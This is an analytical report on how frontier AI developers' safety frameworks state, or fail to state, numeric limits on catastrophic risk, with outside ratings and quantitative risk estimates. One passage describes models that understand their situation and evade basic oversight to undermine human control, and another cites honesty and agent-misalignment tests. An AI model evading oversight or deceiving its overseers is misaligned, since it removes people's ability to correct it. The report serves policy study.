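At least twelve developers have published frameworks. Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Magic and Naver. METR describes the frameworks' common purpose as keeping risks "at an acceptable level". An outside assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gave frameworks a median score of 18%.

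Some of these developers come closer to a numeric likelihood limit than Anthropic does with "very low" and "low". NVIDIA scores likelihood and multiplies that score by other scores. Meta publishes percentages that it calls risk acceptance criteria. Google DeepMind promises to limit the increase in the likelihood of harm, but doesn't specify the limit.

### Scores for likelihood

NVIDIA is best known for its AI training chips, but it also publishes its own models. In the version of *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* that applies from August 2025, Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) describe how the company assesses these models. They define a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced existing models, and state that NVIDIA isn't developing any.

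NVIDIA first rates each model on its intended use, its capabilities and how autonomously it operates, and the highest of the three ratings puts the model in one of five categories. Object-recognition software might be in category 1 if it is used on shop shelves, but would be in category 3 in an operating theatre. A frontier model goes into category 5, and an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, has to approve its risk assessment. Ordinary safeguards don't lower a model's category, although technical restrictions on where people can use it may.

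Simkin and colleagues write that the category is "correlated to the maximum permissible harm", and cite Koessler and colleagues' paper on risk thresholds. But they don't give an amount of harm for any of the five categories.

A more detailed assessment then gives each hazard a score between 1 and 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The first term stands for likelihood, the second for severity and the third for what NVIDIA calls observability.

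| Component | Possible scores |
|---|---|
| Frequency | High probability 4, medium 3, low 2, very low 1 |
| Duration | Permanent 2, intermittent 1, transient 0.5 |
| Speed of onset | Instantaneous 2, rapid 1, gradual or cumulative 0.5 |
| Detectability | Latent fault 2, hard to detect 1, easily detectable 0.5 |
| Predictability | Random 2, uniform 1, localized 0.5 |

In the template that accompanies this scale, the hazard is a model that spreads disinformation. Three controls together reduce its score from 49 to 5, but the template doesn't show the component scores. The following set comes close:

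1. At first, the hazard has a high probability (4). It is intermittent (1) and instantaneous (2), so severity is 3. It is also latent (2) and random (2), so observability is 4. The score is 4 × 3 × 4 = 48.
2. Blocking toxic prompts reduces the frequency to very low (1).
3. Limiting how fast people can send requests slows the onset from instantaneous to rapid (1), so severity falls to 2.
4. A hidden watermark makes the output easy to detect (0.5), so observability falls to 2.5.
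5. The score is now 1 × 2 × 2.5 = 5.

The example starts at 48 because no combination in the table produces 49. The nearest possible scores are 48 and 64, so the 49 in the template was probably a placeholder.

A score on this scale doesn't correspond to a probability. NVIDIA doesn't define "high" or "very low" as frequencies, and different probability ratings can produce the same score. A score of 16 could come from a high-probability hazard (4 × 2 × 2) or a very low-probability one (1 × 4 × 4). The scale also understates differences in likelihood. If "high" meant once a year and "very low" meant once in 10,000 years, moving from high to very low would make incidents 10,000 times rarer but only divide the score by four.

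The way the score treats severity is an even bigger obstacle to using it for catastrophes. Severity depends on how long a harm lasts and how suddenly it begins, and no component counts deaths or damage. A permanent, instantaneous harm gets the maximum of 4 whether it kills one person or a million.

NVIDIA doesn't set a maximum score either. Its staff compare the scores before and after safeguards and record any trade-offs, but Simkin and colleagues don't name a score at which the company would refuse to release a model. A separate rating, from 1 to 5, determines the level of approval a model needs. Simkin and colleagues explain that people perceive risk differently, so "the exact quantity of each individual risk does not provide much insight", and that comparisons between models and types of risk are far more valuable. Such comparisons make sense for engineers who have to decide which hazard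 to work on first, but, like OpenAI's comparisons of Astra with its predecessor, they are less helpful for deciding whether to release a model at all.

The document also includes percentages that describe how sure testers are of their measurements, not how likely harm is. NVIDIA may test a model with 50% confidence during development and with 95–99% confidence for the published model card.

Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, uses verbal grades instead of scores like NVIDIA's. Its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework (Cohere, 2025) rates the likelihood and severity of harms "that may arise in enterprise contexts" from low to very high. These grades have the same weakness as the verbal ratings that the EU code permits.

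Cohere's focus on business customers also makes it unclear whether the likelihood refers to one customer or to all of them. If each of 1,000 customers had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a serious incident, the chance of at least one incident among them would be about 1% a year. "Low" might fairly describe the risk from one customer but not the combined risk. When Cohere announced the framework, it said the framework focused on real-world risks and the needs of its enterprise customers, such as keeping their data secure. That is a sensible way for a supplier to choose what to test, but most victims of a pandemic or an attack on a power grid would not be Cohere's customers. For the grades to work as a numeric likelihood limit, each would need a range of probabilities, and the framework would need a rule against releasing a model above a certain grade.

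### Percentages as acceptance criteria

Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, replaces a framework from February 2025. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as low-skilled people obtaining known biological weapons, or a cyberattack that causes "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". It doesn't specify how many deaths or how much money these phrases mean. For each outcome, Meta writes scenarios that could lead to it and tests whether a model could "substantially contribute" to them, meaning that the model would be "a material factor".

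A model that could do so once deployed is at the High level. It is at the Critical level if continuing to develop it could have that effect, or if deploying it could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. In the 2025 version, the response to a Critical model was "Stop", and a High model could not be released. Meta has changed these to "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". It also made the levels easier to reach, because previously a model counted only if it could "uniquely enable" a scenario. More models should therefore need extra safeguards, but neither level rules out going ahead. Development of a Critical model may continue "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels", and Meta doesn't define those levels.

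Meta mentions likelihood in its explanation of the Critical level. It counts new risks "whose likelihood or severity we cannot adequately characterize or bound" among those it cannot mitigate. This rule is useful because it makes ignorance about a risk a reason for caution. But bounding a likelihood means showing that it is below some figure, and Meta doesn't give one for any of its risks. Meta also writes of determining "an upper bound of the risk" from a model, by which it means testing the model at its most capable and without safeguards.

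Meta is more specific about test results:

| Test | Cut-off | How Meta uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple hacking challenges | Below 75% success within ten attempts, in every category | The model's cyber risk is moderate or lower |
| BioTIER, questions that could help someone make biological weapons | At least 80% refused or answered safely, and at least 40% under adversarial attack | Example of a criterion for accepting risk |
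| MASK, a test of honesty | A score of at least 40% | Example of a criterion for accepting risk, once a model has certain capabilities |
| Agent Misalignment, a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents | A score of at most 50% | Same as for MASK |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks contain no comparable pass marks for safeguards. Because Meta published its marks in advance, outsiders can check test results against them and notice if the company lowers them. However, Meta calls the last three sets of figures illustrative and reserves the right to revise them.

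They are also lenient. A model could pass while giving unsafe answers to one in five of the BioTIER questions, and to three in five when testers attack its safeguards. It could presumably also pass Agent Misalignment while misbehaving in half of the scenarios. Meta says that it may demand more if a model's capabilities or deployment increase the risk, and that it considers results on harmful tendencies alongside other evidence.

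The hacking cut-off is stricter than it looks because a model has ten attempts at each challenge. If the attempts were independent, a model with only a 13% chance of success on each would solve a challenge about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). Meta provisionally rates a model High if it reaches the cut-off, pending tests on more realistic attacks. Breaking into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off the standard alarms, for example, would confirm the rating.

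None of these scores is the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of dangerous questions, and an attacker asks it ten different ones, once each. If the answers are independent, the attacker has about an 89% chance of success when one harmful answer is enough (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but about a 1 in 10 million chance when all ten are needed (0.2¹⁰). The benchmark score is the same in both cases, and it doesn't measure how many people will try. The same limits apply to xAI's policy, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still listed as a draft in March 2025. The policy gives figures for deaths and damage as well as benchmark cut-offs, but a severity threshold and a test score together don't give a probability.

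Meta also calls quantifying risks and benefits "an imperfect science", partly because both emerge gradually and over different periods, and partly because many effects, such as the value of scientific research, are hard to measure. These reasons apply more strongly to benefits than to the risks in this framework. The framework covers only catastrophes whose effects are immediate or impossible to remedy, and Meta leaves gradual harms to other company processes. The number of deaths from a biological attack is also easier to define than the value of a scientific discovery.

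For now, Meta aims to preserve the benefits of AI while maintaining "an appropriate level of risk". It agrees that the field needs more research on measuring risk, but the priorities it lists are better tests, stronger safeguards and more advanced monitoring after release. In the preparedness reports it promises to publish with new frontier models, Meta will rate each model's risk as critical, high, or moderate or lower, but its framework doesn't require the reports to include a probability.

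### An "acceptable" increase in likelihood

Google DeepMind's main rule is worded like a numeric likelihood limit but has no number. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, the company considers its safeguards adequate if evidence suggests that "the increase in likelihood of harm" from releasing a model has been reduced "to an acceptable level". Koessler and colleagues' template for a risk threshold is almost identical, but it limits the increase to a specific number of percentage points instead of "an acceptable level".

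This was still the latest known version in autumn 2026. It is the newest version listed in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety*, and the company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, from October 2026, assesses the model against the same kinds of capability levels.

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The phrase "expected harm" implies both a probability and a size of harm, but the company gives no figure for either. In April it added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is "significant but not severe", again without figures.

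Google DeepMind lists most of what its staff would need to estimate a probability. They can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will release the model, what other public models can do, and how often people have attempted similar misuse. For anything else, the company refers to "expert-driven estimates of other parameters". Suppose there are 20 serious attempts at misuse each year, 5% of them get past the safeguards, and 1% of those lead to severe harm. The expected frequency is 20 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.01 per year, or one case per century on average. Staff could compare this with a numeric limit, but the framework doesn't set one. It also doesn't require them to do the calculation or express their conclusion as a number.

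What counts as an "increase" also depends on the baseline, and Google DeepMind uses two. When it decides whether a model has reached a Critical Capability Level for misuse, it compares the model with a world without generative AI. When it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can also consider what rival models already make possible. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and poorly protected, its own release probably adds little risk.

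The increase in risk from a new model can differ greatly depending on whether the comparison is with a world without generative AI or with the present. Suppose the annual chance of a severe biological attack was 10 in 10,000 before generative AI, existing models have raised it to 50 in 10,000, and a new model would raise it to 51. The increase is 41 in 10,000 from the level before generative AI, but only 1 in 10,000 from the present level. Ten such releases would add 10 in 10,000, as much as the original risk, even though each could pass as a marginal increase. A numeric limit on the increase from a single release wouldn't prevent this without a limit on the total as well.

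Google DeepMind was slower to write an acceptance rule for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend and becomes difficult to control. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (22 September 2025) included no acceptance criteria for the misalignment levels because the levels were "exploratory and intended for illustration only". Their immaturity doesn't explain the absence of numbers elsewhere in the framework, because the company already had acceptance criteria for misuse and automated AI research, and those were also in words.

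Version 3.1 closed this gap. It replaced the exploratory levels with a single tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches this level if it understands its circumstances and can get round basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. The company can then accept the risk if its security is adequate and it judges either that safeguards have brought the remaining risk to an acceptable level or that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make significant harm a material risk. The company must make this judgement before external release and high-risk internal use, but not before further development.

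Google DeepMind's "very unlikely" sets a limit in words on the likelihood that a model has dangerous tendencies, not on the likelihood of harm. The company doesn't specify a probability. If the phrase means less than 5%, the company could approve 20 different models at just under that level and expect about one to have such tendencies.

It does explain that its assessments will often be partly subjective because "the science of AI risk assessment is still developing". It also calls for safeguards proportionate to the expected impact of a model's risk, "balancing safety with innovation".

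## External ratings of how developers state their risk tolerance

Two non-profits have checked whether developers' frameworks state a risk tolerance, and neither has found one that limits the probability of a catastrophe. SaferAI, which specialises in AI risk management, did the more detailed assessment. Its *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 and revised in early 2026, scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. All twelve scored 0% on the criterion for a fully numeric risk tolerance. The Future of Life Institute gives companies letter grades but doesn't grade risk tolerance separately. Its reviewers have also complained that thresholds are rarely quantitative.

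### The standard behind SaferAI's scores

SaferAI took its criteria from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which adapts methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Like Koessler and colleagues, Campos and colleagues want a developer to start with a risk tolerance, which it then translates into pairs of measurable thresholds. One threshold in each pair is for a risk indicator, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. The other is for a control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. When a model reaches the first threshold, the developer must meet the second, or pause development if it can't.

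The tolerance determines how strict the safeguards have to be. Suppose a developer accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model enables a major attack on a power grid:

1. The developer estimates that a model scoring 70% on the hacking tasks would create a 2% annual chance of such an attack if it had no safeguards.
2. The safeguards therefore have to stop at least 95% of attacks, which reduces the chance to 0.1% (2% × 0.05).
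3. A later model scores 90%, and the estimate without safeguards rises to 10%. The safeguards now have to stop 99%.
4. If the developer had chosen a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, the later model would need safeguards that stop 99.9%.

The example assumes that risk falls in proportion to the share of attacks stopped. In general, once a developer has a risk model, any two of the three quantities (tolerance, capability and safeguards) determine the third. A developer that specifies only capabilities and safeguards has therefore accepted some level of risk without stating it. Campos and colleagues point out that most outsiders can't work out that level. They are especially concerned that, without a defined tolerance, risk could keep rising as models improve and safeguards become less adequate.

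They would prefer a tolerance that gives numbers for both probability and severity, such as a maximum chance per year of a given amount of economic damage. In the short term, they would also accept a numeric probability attached to a harm described in words. Their example is "No more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure.

They suggest surveying experts to connect such a limit to test results. For example, a panel could decide which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. Testers could then use that task as a risk indicator.

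Campos and colleagues think that regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, and that until then developers should set their own, consult the public, and justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries.

### Scores for setting a tolerance

SaferAI divides the definition of a risk tolerance into three criteria, which carry equal weight:

- **In words:** the framework sets out the most risk the company will accept in each area. A scenario is enough.
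- **Partly numeric:** the tolerance includes a probability, but may describe the harm in words.
- **Fully numeric:** the tolerance has numbers for both probability and severity.

These make up 80% of the score for setting a tolerance. The other 20% depends on how the company chose it, including whether it consulted the public or regulators. Only Google DeepMind scored anything on that part, for mentioning that it used research and information from industry forums.

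| Developer | In words | Partly numeric | Fully numeric | Total for setting a tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 0% | 16% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 9% |
| Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 0% | 7% each |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% each |

Even these low totals overstate how close the frameworks are to a numeric likelihood limit. Meta received its 75% for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from fraud. xAI received its 50% for a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These statements describe which harms count as catastrophic, so they are closer to severity thresholds than to limits on risk. Meta's 22% therefore doesn't measure its progress towards limiting the probability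 of those outcomes.

The three scores of 10% for a partly numeric tolerance were not given for probabilities either. Meta got its 10% for hoping that its framework would encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits. OpenAI and Magic got theirs for defining severe harm partly in numbers. xAI had also defined severe harm in numbers but got 0%, which seems inconsistent. On a strict reading of the criterion, which requires "quantitative probabilities", all twelve should have scored zero.

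SaferAI describes a fully numeric tolerance as a product of severity and probability, but the example in its glossary keeps the two numbers separate: a less than 1% chance of more than $500 million in damage per year. Separate numbers can be useful because a company might want to be stricter about a larger disaster even when the expected loss is the same. For example, a 1% chance of losing $500 million and a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $500 billion both have an expected loss of $5 million. None of the twelve frameworks has either a product or a pair of numbers.

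Developers also can't improve their risk tolerance scores much by copying one another. SaferAI calculated that a company matching the best developer on every criterion would score only 23% for setting a risk tolerance, one percentage point above Meta's actual score. The same company would score 75% for risk governance, which covers matters such as audits and board oversight. SaferAI suggests that companies can borrow governance practices from banking or nuclear power, whereas some of the methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

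The overall ranking barely reflects risk tolerance, because the three criteria for defining one account for only 7% of the total score. Anthropic ranked first overall with 34%, although it scored 7% for setting a tolerance. Fully meeting all three criteria would have raised its overall score to about 40%. Cohere scored highest (75%) for giving priority to severe and probable risks, since its framework grades the likelihood and severity of harms in words. But it ranked last overall and scored among the lowest on tolerance, because a company can rank its risks without deciding how much risk is too much.

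### A disagreement about xAI's safeguard target

SaferAI also looked for numeric safeguard performance targets. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that none of the twelve developers specified a measurable threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 10% for these targets, and the other ten scored zero.

The Future of Life Institute reached a different conclusion about xAI. In its November 2025 comparison of eight companies, it noted that xAI's August 2025 framework set two numeric thresholds. The company's models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, an honesty test that Meta also uses.

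SaferAI had reviewed the same version of xAI's framework. Its criterion requires a company to pair each safeguard target with the capability that makes it necessary, and the Future of Life Institute agrees that xAI didn't connect its thresholds to particular threats or safeguards. That could explain a low score, but on SaferAI's scale 0% means the framework doesn't mention the item at all. SaferAI's statement that no developer specified a measurable threshold is therefore too strong.

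The Future of Life Institute lists these figures under "Setting a Risk Tolerance", although they measure a model's answers rather than the harm that follows.

SaferAI's finding is also out of date for Meta. Meta's April 2026 pass marks would probably have raised its score for numeric safeguard targets, though not for a fully numeric risk tolerance.

### The independence and limits of SaferAI's ratings

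Three of the study's six authors, Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, also helped write the standard it applies, so a low score partly measures how far a company is from SaferAI's idea of good risk management. SaferAI calls the standard aspirational and accepts that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Other raters have ranked the same companies quite differently. SaferAI scored Meta at 21% overall and Google DeepMind at 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, which rates developers on a wider range of safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

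SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, according to a footnote in the study. G42 came third overall with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and scored 90% on several criteria, including external audits and having a risk committee of senior managers. SaferAI's role is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't seem to have affected the result for risk tolerance. G42 did not adopt a numeric limit, even with SaferAI's help, and got the same 7% as Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft.

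The scores of zero for a fully numeric tolerance are more reliable than the rankings, because they don't depend on SaferAI's weights and anybody could disprove one by finding a probability in the framework. Most other scores require more judgement. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed everything. They published more than 100,000 words of reasoning so that readers could challenge individual scores, but SaferAI acknowledges that reasonable evaluators could disagree, for instance on whether a framework addresses a criterion "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%).

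SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 50%, the highest score of the twelve, on whether its thresholds keep risk below its tolerance, but only 4% for setting a tolerance. The 50% was for explaining how its security levels relate to particular threats. That explanation is useful, but it can't show that risk stays below a limit the company hasn't stated.

Another limitation SaferAI lists is that it scored frameworks, not conduct. A company may have stricter rules internally than it publishes, or may fail to keep its public promises. As an example of the latter, SaferAI cites xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. SaferAI argues that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell whether a company's practice is better or worse than its framework. The study also excludes model cards and other documents outside the frameworks,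 so it would have missed a numeric limit that a company published only in a risk report.

The other limitation is that SaferAI checked whether a commitment exists, not whether it is a good one. A high score would show that outsiders could check a company's limit, but the limit could still be unsafe. A developer that adopted the limit Campos and colleagues use as an example, a 10% annual chance of a model enabling damage to critical infrastructure, could get full marks for a partly numeric tolerance in that area while accepting about one such incident every ten years. A separate criterion asks companies to justify a tolerance that is looser than those in other industries, but it carries less than a third of the weight of the numeric criteria combined.

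### The Future of Life Institute's index

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared each company's framework with Measure 4.1 of the EU code. It found qualitative capability thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. It treated Anthropic's thresholds as the upper bound of the risk that Anthropic considers manageable with its existing safeguards, which was the closest it came to identifying a risk tolerance for the company. It also noted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained how it chose its thresholds.

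The comparison overstates what the EU code requires. In the Future of Life Institute's paraphrase, signatories must set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". That suggests a measurable limit on risk, but the official text requires only measurable capability tiers. In the paraphrase, companies must also justify why their approach "ensures safety", while under the code they must justify why the risks are acceptable.

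The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, concluded that companies fell short of emerging standards, including the EU code, and listed measurable thresholds among the basic requirements they failed to meet. A company with vague capability tiers would fall short of the code, but a company without a numeric likelihood limit would not fail it for that reason.

In the next edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. They found that thresholds in the frameworks were "rarely quantitative", a weakness that had persisted since earlier editions. The summary is milder (frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds"), but "rarely" describes the frameworks more accurately.

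The institute now recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones", and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable and "risk-tiered". A company could make a threshold quantitative just by adding a test score, but to tie the threshold to risk, it would also have to show what that score implies about the chance of harm. The recommendation to Anthropic is therefore fairly close to what Campos and colleagues propose, but the institute doesn't explicitly ask any of the four companies to state a maximum probability.

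The index is not fully independent confirmation of SaferAI's findings. For its section on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although the institute's own reviewers did the grading. The reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute published only their average grades, so readers can't tell how much a missing risk tolerance lowered any company's grade.

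The grades and SaferAI's tolerance scores also put the companies in different orders:

| Developer | Future of Life Institute's grade for safety frameworks, July 2026 | SaferAI's score for setting a tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 7% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 4% |
| Meta | C- | 22% |
| xAI | D | 13% |

Some of the difference may come from changes to the frameworks between the two assessments. But the institute's grade also covers how companies identify risks, mitigate them and govern their decisions, so a company can score well without stating a clear risk tolerance. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- without publishing a framework, partly because reviewers gave them credit for signing safety commitments and having dedicated safety teams.

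### Rescoring since 2025

SaferAI rescored two companies that revised their frameworks during the study. Google DeepMind's score for defining a risk tolerance fell after it replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0. Version 2.0 had illustrated one threshold for automated AI research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind had also begun to allow comparisons with competitors' models when deciding whether a risk was acceptable. xAI also lost points, mainly for weaker commitments on outside testing and incident response, and not for its risk tolerance.

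Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy after SaferAI's assessment period ended, so its 7% score is for version 2.2. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI last updated its ranking of frameworks in July 2026, so the current scores may differ from the study's. Scores for tolerances stated in words could have risen or fallen. For example, Anthropic has dropped its promise to keep risk below acceptable levels, while OpenAI has added a second framework with a lower severity threshold. But none of the newer frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta or Google DeepMind states a maximum probability of catastrophe, so all four should still score zero on SaferAI's criterion for a fully numeric tolerance.

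## Published attempts to calculate catastrophic AI risk

A developer with a numeric likelihood limit would also need an estimate to compare with it. Researchers have published several estimates since 2025, mostly for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the calculation is possible. But the estimates are rough. Some range from a tenth of the central figure to ten times it. The experts' median forecast for one input was about five times too high when a laboratory trial tested it. Researchers have hardly any data for estimating the risk of loss of control.

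### From a scenario to a probability

Analysts build up a likelihood in much the same way whether they are studying a reactor accident or an AI-assisted attack:

1. They choose a scenario that is specific enough to estimate, such as criminals shutting down a regional power grid.
2. They break it into steps that all have to happen. Somebody has to try, get into the network and then cause the damage.
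3. They estimate each step twice, once without the AI model and once with it.
4. They multiply the estimates together. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.
5. They give each input a range and work out what range this implies for the answer.

Every figure in this example is invented. Criminal groups attack the grid 20 times a year, and without AI 0.1% of the attacks succeed. That is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 successes a year, or one every 50 years. With unrestricted help from a model, 0.2% would succeed, adding 0.02 successes a year. The developer's safeguard blocks 90% of this help, so the model adds 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 successes a year, or one extra success every 500 years.

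If the developer's limit is 0.001 extra successes a year, the model is at twice the limit. The developer could meet the limit with a safeguard that blocks 95% of the help.

The result depends on three uncertain inputs: the number of attempts, the increase in the success rate, and the share of the help that gets past the safeguard. If the developer's figure for each is ten times too low, there are actually 200 attempts a year, AI raises the success rate by one percentage point, and the safeguard blocks nothing. The model then adds two successful attacks a year, a thousand times the estimate. If each figure is ten times too high, the model adds one successful attack every 500,000 years.

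These are extreme cases because all three errors are in the same direction. Unrelated errors partly cancel out, and analysts usually allow for this with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If each input has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of its estimate, the result has a 90% chance of being within a factor of roughly 50 of its own estimate. In the example, that range is from one extra success in 25,000 years to one in 10 years.

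The limit of 0.001 is well inside that range, so the developer can't be confident whether the model is above or below it. The developer could still use the limit by requiring a margin. To be about 95% sure of meeting the limit, it would need a safeguard that it expects to block about 99.9% of the help, instead of 95%.

### Cyberattacks: from test scores to expected losses

SaferAI, the non-profit that scored developers' risk tolerances, has also tried to produce the estimates that a numeric tolerance would need. Its main difficulty is that no data connect a model's test scores to real attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out its approach, which fills this gap with expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting estimates from specialists. Experts first answer alone, then discuss and revise their answers. Analysts combine the final answers mathematically,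 so the experts don't have to agree.

SaferAI first tried this on a single step of an attack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a criminal group that has got into a large American company through a phishing email and now has to create and install malware. Professional forecasters had put its chance of success without AI at 25%. Cybersecurity experts then looked at five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve these five tasks. For each one, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest its AI model could solve.

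Of the twenty experts invited, seven answered every question. The researchers excluded answers from two people who had misread the question. According to the remaining estimates, the models then available raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and a model that could solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%.

Much of that last range came from a disagreement between two discussion groups that had seen the same material. For the second-hardest task, the final estimates were 55% to 60% in Group A and 33% in Group B. Group A thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a model this capable would help them a lot. Group B thought hacking puzzles are isolated problems, whereas real malware has to work in a messy environment. The discussion may have widened the gap, since one member of Group A moved from 40% to 55% after hearing the others.

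More Cybench results wouldn't settle this disagreement, because the groups disagreed about what the results mean. Murray and colleagues recommend trials that measure directly how much a model helps people with a realistic task. They didn't check their estimates against real attacks. Their estimates also cover only one of the scenario's six components and assume the criminals have already got past the model's safeguards, so a developer couldn't compare the estimates with a limit on successful attacks.

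The follow-up covers whole attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they calculated:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The result is in dollars a year, which is the right unit for a limit on expected loss. An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step, so small improvements compound. If an attack has five steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60%, the attack succeeds about 8% of the time.

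Nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part, and they worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Even this one scenario required 50 estimates from each expert per round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

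On the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Combining all the inputs made the gap much wider, and in some cases the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times larger. The researchers acknowledge that the other eight results may therefore be too low.

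The human experts' ranges weren't reliable either. An expert who disagrees with the others should normally be less certain and give a wider range. The correlation between disagreement and range width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts, so for some of them the two were almost unrelated.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in October 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two (espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies) it appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but part of the fall came from how the researchers converted ranges into averages. For quantities, they used a distribution whose mean is:

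mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose that without AI, attackers most likely make 10 attempts a year, with a range of 5 to 75. The mean is (5 + 4 × 10 + 75) / 6 = 20. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to 5 to 15, the mean falls to 10 and expected damage halves.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but consider them useful for ranking risks and deciding which defences to improve first. They left out how defenders might respond and how often safeguards would stop attackers from getting help. A developer would need at least the second of these to estimate residual risk. They also didn't separately model rare, very large losses, which matter most for a limit on catastrophes.

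The results also became outdated quickly. For attacks on large infrastructure, the simulated experts assumed that current AI couldn't yet give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, but OpenAI's Astra was producing them less than a year later.

### Biological attacks: a calculation that could support a limit

In the GovAI report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) calculated the chance that one person or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. He multiplied the number of people with a given level of training by the share who could make a virus, the share who could get past practical obstacles and law enforcement, and the share who would try in a given year. He then estimated the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people, and the total number of deaths.

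He compared the present risk with the risk in a future where AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory and helps them write an attack plan that security experts would rate as satisfactory. The figures in brackets are 90% ranges, and the AI column assumes no additional safeguards.

| Result | Without this AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
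| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,000 to 305,000) |

The number of people able to make a virus rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people are science graduates, and Righetti assumes they are less likely to attempt an attack than researchers with doctorates in laboratory biology, many of whom were already capable.

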